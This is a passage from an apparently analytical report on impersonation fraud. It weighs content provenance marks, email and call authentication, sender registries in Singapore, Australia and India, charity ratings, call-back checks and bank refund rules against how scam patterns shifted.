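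| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect and keep standard provenance data where feasible, show users whether it reliably identifies AI or camera content, and let them inspect it |
| January 2027 | Platforms that host AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems that fail to add the required marks |
| January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders sold in California | Offer users the option of adding provenance data |

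The platform duty of January 2027 is the most likely to help charities, because it addresses the loss of records during uploads. It could also cause new confusion. Young and colleagues warn that it may lead platforms to show older kinds of metadata, which anyone can edit, alongside signed records. They also doubt the law's requirement that marks be permanent or extremely hard to remove, because current technology cannot meet it against a capable attacker.

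### How much marks help an impersonated institution

The decision model can show how much depends on adoption. Suppose that one in ten video appeals in a charity's name is fake, that the fakes look perfect, and that 1% of them carry an apparently valid record, perhaps through a stolen key. For a donor who ignores records, any appeal then has a 90% chance of being genuine. The next table shows how a record changes that chance.

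| Genuine appeals that arrive with a valid record | Chance an appeal is genuine if it has no record | Chance it is genuine if it has one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.6% | 97.8% |
| 50% | 82.0% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 31.3% | 99.9% |

When only 5% of genuine appeals carry a record, a missing record lowers the chance that an appeal is genuine by less than half a percentage point. The few appeals that do carry one benefit immediately, because their 97.8% chance of being genuine is above the 95.2% a donor needs when a fake would cost her twenty times what a genuine appeal is worth. If 95% of genuine appeals carried a record and the donor accepted only appeals with one, she could keep responding until about 83% of all appeals were fake, compared with 5% in the earlier case of near-perfect fakes. This would hurt honest charities whose appeals still lacked a record, because most appeals without one would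 then be fake.

These figures hold only if copied videos are rare. If one fake in five reused a genuine signed video, the chance that a signed appeal was genuine would fall from 99.8% to 95.7% in the middle row, which is barely high enough to act on. A donor can protect herself by giving through the address in the signed video and ignoring the link beneath it, but she has to know not to trust the link.

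An institution can act before everyone else adopts the standard. A charity could announce that it signs every video it publishes, which would give viewers reason to distrust any unsigned video in its name. Singapore's banks did something similar when they stopped sending links. The announcement would help little on a service that removes signatures, because the charity's own videos would also appear unsigned there. It would work best on the charity's website, where donors are already fairly safe from impersonation.

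Signed originals may be more useful after a fraud than during one. If a fake video of a charity's director circulates, journalists and regulators can compare it with the charity's signed archive. Unlike a donor scrolling through a feed, they have time to use several tools and weigh an uncertain result. A signature cannot prove that the director never said the words in the fake, but a complete archive makes the charity's denial easier to believe.

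Provenance marks help least with ordinary phone calls and text messages, where impersonation of banks and public bodies is most common. These carry no manifest that the recipient can check, and the C2PA standard covers text only in formats such as PDF and Office documents. A customer who hears a cloned voice on the phone has no file to inspect, so proof of who is calling matters more to her than a mark inside the content, and that proof depends on the phone network and the bank. For charities that raise money through online video, marks could noticeably reduce the number of convincing fakes once platforms keep and display them, though probably not before 2027.

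## Registries and verified senders

A signature on a video can show who made it, but a customer can tell who is contacting her only if someone has already recorded who may use a given name, number or web address, and someone checks each call or message against that record. A sender registry is a record of this kind kept by a regulator or industry body. Email, phone calls, texts and websites each have their own system, and in most of them the recipient sees very little of the check.

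### Email

Anyone can put a bank's address in the "from" line of an email. Three linked standards let the recipient's email provider detect this. With SPF, the bank publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, its servers sign each message, and the bank publishes the key for checking the signature. With DMARC, a message passes only if the domain in the address the reader sees (the part after the @ sign) matches the domain that approved the server or signed the message.

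The bank also publishes an instruction for messages that fail. Elets BFSI's *Two in five Indian banks are leaving customers at risk* lists three options: monitor, which still delivers the fake; quarantine, which usually sends it to the spam folder; and reject, which blocks it. According to the same article, the email security company Proofpoint checked the instructions of 80 Indian banks in January 2026 and found that 61% had chosen reject, 28% quarantine and 10% monitor.

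DMARC protects only the exact domain. A criminal who buys a similar one can publish valid records for it, and his emails will pass. The fake Red Cross appeal from "redcross.biz" in Robb and Wendel's test could have passed this way. Email from a hijacked account also passes. Recipients can still notice a similar domain by reading the address, but many email programs show only the sender's name. Displaying the address, which made fakes easy to spot in Robb and Wendel's first test inbox, may help as much as another technical standard.

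### Phone calls

The American system for verifying phone calls is STIR/SHAKEN. Large US phone companies had to adopt it by mid-2021 on the parts of their networks that use internet technology. The caller's phone company attaches a signed statement to the call with one of three grades. The top grade means that the company knows the caller and knows that the caller may use the displayed number. The middle grade means that it knows the caller but not whether the caller may use the number, and the lowest means only that the call entered through its network. The recipient's phone company checks the signature. Depending on the phone and network, the recipient may see a tick, the words "caller verified" or nothing.

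A criminal who rents a number legally can get the top grade for it, because the grade covers the number, not the caller's honesty or the name he gives. The signature is also lost if the call passes through older equipment. An honest charity that hires a call centre to ring donors and display the charity's own number may get only the middle grade if the call centre's phone company doesn't know that the charity agreed.

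Since December 2022, Singapore's phone companies have blocked calls from abroad that falsely display a Singapore number. IMDA, the country's telecoms regulator, counted around 700 million international calls with a Singapore prefix in the first nine months of 2022 and 18 million in the same months of 2023, a fall of 97%.

Criminals then made more use of genuine Singapore numbers. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024* reports that police shut down more than 57,700 scam-related mobile lines that year, up from 9,200 in 2023. Some of that increase must come from greater police effort, but the brief also describes syndicates increasingly buying local SIM cards. Since February 2026, nobody may register more than ten SIM cards on monthly contracts.

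Singapore had 1,631 scams that began with a phone call in the first half of 2026, about half as many as a year earlier, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. Impersonation of government officials, which mostly happens by phone call or WhatsApp, rose from 589 cases in the first half of 2024 to 1,762 in the first half of 2025. It then fell to 1,363 in the first half of 2026, still more than twice the 2024 figure, with losses of S$90.8 million. In 94% of the 2026 cases, the victim first spoke to someone posing as an employee of a bank, phone company or other financial firm, who then transferred the call to a false official. Criminals don't need a forged number for this scam because it relies on the conversation.

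### Singapore's register of text senders

A text message can display a name, such as that of the bank OCBC, instead of a number. The sender chooses this name, called a sender ID, and phones group texts by it. A fake text could therefore appear in the same thread as the bank's genuine messages.

Singapore first tried an industry scheme, but spoofed texts with a registered name could still reach people, the communications ministry told Parliament (MCI, 2022). In March 2022 Singapore set up its own registry, and phone companies began to block texts that used a registered name without permission. By August more than 120 organisations had joined voluntarily (IMDA, 2022). On 31 January 2023 registration became compulsory for every organisation that sends texts under a name (IMDA, *Enhanced measures against scam SMS*, 2023). Texts under unregistered names now arrive labelled "Likely-SCAM". Registrations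 rose from 198 in October 2022 to nearly 4,000 in December 2023. Commsrisk reported that blocking would replace the label from the end of July 2023, but IMDA's later summary still describes a label.

IMDA says text scams fell by about two-thirds after the voluntary registry opened, and by 70% in the three months after registration became compulsory. Commsrisk puts the first fall at 64%, measured from the last quarter of 2021 to the second quarter of 2022. That comparison makes the registry look more effective than it was, because the starting quarter included the wave of fake OCBC texts.

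Commsrisk also reports that texts accounted for 10% of scam reports in 2021 and about 8% in the second quarter of 2022. Combining these shares with the police totals gives a rough estimate of the size of the distortion, shown in the table below. The 2024 row uses the police count of 1,285 cases, and the 2025 row applies the 65% fall that MDDI (2026), the ministry for digital development, reported to Parliament.

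| Period | Scams that began with a text, per quarter | Main protection in place |
|---|---|---|
| January to September 2021 | about 300 | None, then a pilot from August |
| October to December 2021 | about 1,500 | Pilot |
| April to June 2022 | about 540 | Voluntary registry, and no links in bank texts |
| 2024 | about 320 | Compulsory registry and label |
| 2025 | about 110 | The same, with stricter SIM card enforcement |

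After the voluntary registry opened, text scams were still more common than before the OCBC wave. Banks had also stopped sending links in January 2022, so the drop from the peak cannot all be attributed to the registry. ISPreview links the 64% fall to the "Likely-SCAM" label, but the fall came before the label existed.

Singapore's later figures are more convincing. By 2025 text scams had fallen to roughly a third of their level before the wave, although the total number of scams had risen by more than 50%. Texts accounted for 10% of scam cases in 2021, 2.5% in 2024 and about 1.2% in 2025. But the share of mobile users who noticed suspicious texts also fell steeply over these years in Britain, which had only a voluntary registry, so some of Singapore's improvement might have come without a mandatory one.

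### Whether the fraud moved

Scams in Singapore rose from 31,728 in 2022 to 46,563 in 2023, the year sender registration became compulsory, and to 51,501 in 2024. Scammers switching from texts to other channels can explain only a little of this rise. Scams by text fell by about 1,100 a year between 2021 and 2024, while the total rose by more than 27,000. Most of the growth came from other frauds, such as fake jobs and sales of goods that never arrive, which criminals ran through social media and messaging apps.

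The total then fell sharply, and the next table shows where. The 2025 figures, except those for texts, are from the Singapore Police Force's *Infographic for ASCB 2025*.

| First contact with the victim | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging apps | 15,145 | 9,355 | −38% |
| Social media | 14,991 | 10,448 | −30% |
| Phone calls | 6,739 | 5,477 | −19% |
| Online shopping platforms | 5,079 | 3,804 | −25% |
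| Text messages | 1,285 | about 450 | −65% |
| All scams | 51,501 | 37,308 | −28% |

No other row rose in 2025, which suggests that criminals did not just switch channels. But texts contributed only about 6% of the overall fall, so the registry was a small part of it. Since 2024 the government had also required large platforms to act against scam accounts, and the police had shut down more websites and phone lines.

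Some scams have moved to other messaging services. Fraudsters used to send false demands for unpaid bills in the name of Singapore's Land Transport Authority. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams And Usage Of Online Messaging Channels* (2024), these became much rarer after January 2023, but the criminals then "pivoted" and at least 17 new cases appeared in December 2024. More than half came through iMessage or RCS, the internet-based services built into iPhones and Android phones. The registry doesn't cover either service, but their messages appear beside ordinary texts. Criminals could name a group chat after a registered sender, and the phone would place it with the genuine messages.

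Scammers also impersonated courier companies in 2026. Between 24 June and 15 July, at least 43 people reported false delivery notices from foreign numbers or email addresses made of random characters, with losses of more than S$259,000 (Singapore Police Force, *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams Impersonating Courier Companies*, 2026). Three weeks later, the total had reached 251 cases and S$1.2 million in losses (Singapore Police Force, *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams Impersonating Courier Companies Via Apple Imessage*, 2026). The home affairs ministry had warned that scammers might turn to other channels when it discussed removing links from texts. In August 2026, the government extended its anti-scam code to iMessage and Google's messaging service.

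The new cases are still few compared with the 3,104 phishing cases in the first half of 2026, and phishing losses had by then fallen to S$9.6 million from S$30 million a year earlier. Based on these figures, closing one channel prevented more fraud than it moved elsewhere.

### Whether people trust genuine texts again

People may still doubt real messages even when there are fewer fakes. Singapore's best evidence concerns "gov.sg", the single sender name now used for nearly all government texts. According to the mid-year police brief, agencies have sent 360 million texts under that name, no scam has ever come from it, and 84% of the public recognise it. A text in the gov.sg thread is therefore almost never fake, though some group chats imitate the name.

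People may recognise a sender's name without acting on its messages, and the brief includes no earlier figure for comparison. Its satisfaction score of 79.6% comes from the agencies that send the texts, not the people who receive them. A direct test would compare how many people kept an appointment or paid a bill when the government texted them, before and after the change. The agencies probably have the records to do this.

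Singaporeans still have doubts. The national anti-scam helpline gets around 500 calls a day, and about 84% of callers want to know whether something is a scam. The calls could reflect lasting suspicion, or they could come from people who might have ignored the message if they had no good place to ask about it.

### Australia's register in its first months

Australia's SMS sender ID register began on 1 July 2026. An organisation registers the sender name it uses through its phone company or messaging provider, which must confirm that the organisation has a legitimate reason to use the name, such as a matching business name or trademark (ACMA, *Australian telcos SMS Sender ID Register fact sheet*, 2025). Texts under registered names look as they did before. Texts under any other name are labelled "Unverified", and the phone groups them in one thread. The rule also applies to texts from overseas,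 according to ACMA's *International message providers SMS Sender ID Register fact sheet* (2025).

For now, phone companies label unregistered texts instead of blocking them, to give organisations time to register. *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026), from Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, gives no cut-off date. Phone companies face court penalties of up to A$250,000 for each breach of the rules. ACMA had more than 17,000 names on the register shortly before the launch, and put the previous year's losses to text scams at nearly A$18 million (ACMA's *Some text messages to look different from 1 July* (2026)).

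The register is too new for a fair before-and-after comparison. It will also be harder to judge than Singapore's because it starts with an "Unverified" label that applies both to legitimate businesses that have not yet registered and to scammers. ACMA's chair said at the launch that a text with this label could come from either.

### India's bank-only web domain

In April 2025 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, told all commercial and co-operative banks to move their websites to addresses ending in ".bank.in" (Reserve Bank of India's *Migration to '.bank.in' domain* (2025)). Only regulated banks can register these addresses, through a single institute, IDRBT. Customers still have to check the end of the address themselves.

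Indian banks had until 31 October 2025 to move to the .bank.in domain, but the move has taken much longer. The Paypers' *Over 400 Indian banks migrate to .bank.in domain* reported that over 400 banks had finished, and Indian Cooperative's *Sahakar Sarathi Mobilises Rs 803 Crore; 315 RCBs Migrate to Bank.in* (2026) counts 315 rural co-operative banks that have moved. India has 1,457 urban co-operative banks alone (IANS's *RBI to Reopen Licensing for Urban Cooperative Banks* (2026)). Both migration counts may be out of date, but even large banks were late. Yadav's *ICICI Bank Gets New Web Address* (2026) reported the move of ICICI, one of the biggest, only in September 2026.

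Delay matters because the web address ending is most useful when every real bank has it. Customers can then reject any bank website without it, just as customers of Singapore's banks can reject any text with a link. Until then, an address without the ending proves little. Outlook Money's *Old bank URLs redirect to new domain as migration continues* advises customers that a genuine old address should redirect to the new one, and that an old address with a working login page is probably fake. That is a lot to ask of someone paying a bill. The change also required honest banks to announce new web addresses, as a phishing email would.

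A restricted domain puts all the trust in one registrar, so a weakness there affects every bank. In June 2026 a researcher using the name Srikanth L alleged that the registration portal run by IDRBT, the registrar for Indian banks, had exposed the password hashes (scrambled passwords), phone numbers and email addresses of 5,576 bank employees for 13 months, as SC Media's *Indian bank domain registrar allegedly leaks sensitive data* (2026) reports. These details would have helped a criminal impersonate a bank's staff to the registrar or to the bank's customers. IDRBT had since fixed the most serious flaws, according to CybersecAsia, but neither IDRBT nor the RBI had commented. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan (2026), in *RBI’s Technology Maker-Checker Conundrum*, think the questions about how the system is governed may matter more than the flaws.

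The researcher also found that many .bank.in domains lacked DMARC, whereas 99% of the banks in Proofpoint's count had it in some form. Both can be true, because Proofpoint looked at 80 banks and most of India's banks are small co-operatives. In *RBI’s “.bank.in” Initiative*, register.bank had earlier complained that the RBI specified too few security requirements. register.bank runs the competing ".bank" domain and gains if banks agree, but the researcher's allegations support its complaint on DMARC.

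A criminal can get around the restriction by putting "bank.in" in the middle of a longer address, which a hurried reader on a small screen may not notice, or by phoning the victim instead.

### Charity registers, seals and ratings

Charities have lists too, but most of them don't show whether a particular appeal came from the charity it names. A public charity register shows that an organisation exists and files accounts, and a seal or star rating shows that somebody has examined its finances or conduct. Both are evidence for institutional trust, but a criminal who poses as a real charity can quote its registration number and star rating, and both will be correct when a donor looks them up.

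A fourth star on Charity Navigator raised a charity's donations by 6%, and so did a rise from two stars to three, according to Mayo's summary for The Conversation, which covers about 9,000 charities between 2002 and 2019. Charities with net assets above $5.6 million gained more, 9% for the fourth star and 12% for the third. Improvements that left a charity with a low rating had no effect on donations.

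These figures describe charities that improved. They do not show that donors give less to a charity that loses a star, and they do not measure how much a fraud would cost. Donors who give by habit may never look at the rating again.

Charities also adjust to the rating. Many end up just above the cutoff for the next star, a change equivalent to halving their administrative spending, and Mayo attributes part of it to misreporting. A real charity can therefore get a better rating by misreporting its finances.

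The Netherlands has long had a national accreditation seal for fundraising charities. René Bekkers found in 2003 that donors who knew about the seal trusted charities more and gave more. This was a survey, so the seal may have reassured people, or people who already cared about charities may have been more likely to know about it. The seal can only help with donors who know what it means.

In *Money for Good*, a 2010 survey by the firm Hope Consulting, only about a third of American donors said they did any research before giving. Others may rely on a seal shown in the appeal, but anybody can copy the image onto a leaflet or website. Organisations that issue seals can link the online version to their own page about the charity, which protects the few donors who click it and notice which website they have reached.

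The most useful entry in a charity register may be the charity's web address. A donor who finds the charity in an official register and gives through the address listed there avoids false links, whoever sent the appeal, much as a bank customer avoids an impostor by hanging up and calling the bank back.

### Calling back

If a caller claims to be from her bank, a customer can hang up and ring the number on her card, so she knows who she is talking to. This works even if the fake voice is perfect and the number on her screen is false, and it requires no new technology. In Britain, customers can reach most of the large banks by dialling 159, so they don't need to find the card.

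Calling an institution to check a request helps only if the victim reaches the real institution before she pays. Criminals try to supply the number themselves, and some of the false courier messages in Singapore included a local helpline number. Other criminals keep a landline connected after the victim hangs up, so that her next call still reaches them, or tell her that the bank's staff are under investigation and that she must not contact them.

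Customers who call back may wait on hold, and the bank has to pay staff to answer them. If each of a bank's ten million customers made one extra six-minute call a year, the bank would need about 600 more full-time staff. The bank may also lose business, because customers who have to call back about a routine offer often won't. Singapore's publicly funded helpline does some of this work for the banks, handling roughly 180,000 calls a year in a country of about six million people.

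When an employee of one of Singapore's main retail banks calls a customer, the bank's app sends her a notification as the call begins. If a caller claims to be from the bank and the app shows nothing, she should hang up. This check takes a glance instead of several minutes. A criminal would have to take over her app to defeat it, though he can still claim that the app is out of order, and the check doesn't help people without a smartphone. The government is preparing a single number prefix for its own calls, starting with a police pilot. This would give its calls something like the gov.sg name, provided that phone companies can stop others from displaying the prefix.

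### Making banks and phone companies pay

Registries work only if banks and phone companies maintain them, and these companies have more reason to do so if they have to cover fraud losses. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money split the cost equally. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. Very small businesses and charities with an annual income below £1 million also qualify. The Payment Systems Regulator reported that in the first three months, victims got back 86% of the money lost in the cases the rules covered.

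A refund also changes how suspicious a customer should be. In the earlier estimates, a customer who stood to lose twenty times what a genuine message was worth was better off ignoring every email once 15% were fake. If a refund leaves her with a fifth of the loss, as a £100 deduction does on a £500 fraud, that threshold rises to 47%. With near-perfect fakes, it rises from 5% to 21%. Guaranteed refunds could therefore protect trust in genuine messages even if fakes were no easier to spot, as long as customers know about the guarantee and believe it.

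The equal split matters because the receiving bank, which often let the criminal open the account, now loses money when it does so. A bank can reduce these losses by being careful, but also by being obstructive. It can hold back genuine payments, question customers at length and send more warnings, which the experiments on warnings suggest can increase doubt without improving judgement. Refunds might also make some customers careless, which is why there is a deduction and a negligence rule.

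Under payment rules that European Union negotiators agreed on in November 2025, if a criminal poses as a bank and tricks one of its customers into a payment, the bank must refund the customer, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. An online platform must compensate the bank if the platform knew about the fraudulent content and left it up. The refund requirement gives banks a strong reason to adopt app notifications and strict email settings. It does not cover customers deceived by someone posing as a charity or tax office, so there is less incentive to protect those names.

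Under a framework in force since December 2024, a bank in Singapore bears the loss from a phishing scam if it neglected duties such as sending transaction alerts. If the bank met its duties but a phone company failed in its own, for example by letting through named texts from unauthorised senders, the phone company pays. If both complied, the victim bears the loss. This gives phone companies a direct financial reason to enforce the text registry. However, the framework excludes payments that victims knowingly make themselves, which featured in 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026.

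### Small organisations left outside

Every registry disadvantages honest senders who are not on it. ACMA's *Small businesses and community groups urged to act before SMS changes* (2026) named dentists, schools, childcare centres and family firms among those that might not realise that the Australian rules applied to them. If they did not register, their texts would no longer show the sender's name and would appear in the same thread as scams. ACMA warned that customers might then miss important messages or stop trusting them. Phone companies can offer named texts only to organisations with an Australian Business Number, which an informal community group may lack. Such a group can still text from an ordinary phone number, but its name will not appear as the sender.

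As a register drives criminals away, its "Unverified" label falls increasingly on genuine senders that have not registered, such as dentists and schools. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 texts sent under a name are genuine, that 95% of the genuine ones come from registered senders, and that all the fakes carry the label. At first, 45 genuine texts and 100 fakes are labelled, so 31% of the labelled texts are genuine. If the register then drives nearly all the criminals to other channels and only three fakes remain, that share rises to 94%.

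People who have mostly seen the "Likely-SCAM" label on texts from real shops may reasonably start to ignore it, which would help the few criminals who remain. In a survey reported by MARKETECH APAC, 36% of Singaporean millennials said they willingly clicked links in texts with this label, compared with 8% of those aged 18 to 24. However, a company appears to have sponsored the survey, and the gap between neighbouring age groups is suspiciously large.

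"Unverified" is an accurate label for an unregistered school, but "Likely-SCAM" will often be false. Blocking would avoid the false label but stop all of the school's texts. The better remedy is to let small senders register for free or have a national body send texts for its local branches. Charity ratings have the same gap on a larger scale, since Mayo's 9,000 charities are less than 1% of those in the United States. Donors who learn to give only to charities with stars will pass over a new charity that has no rating, though it has done nothing wrong.
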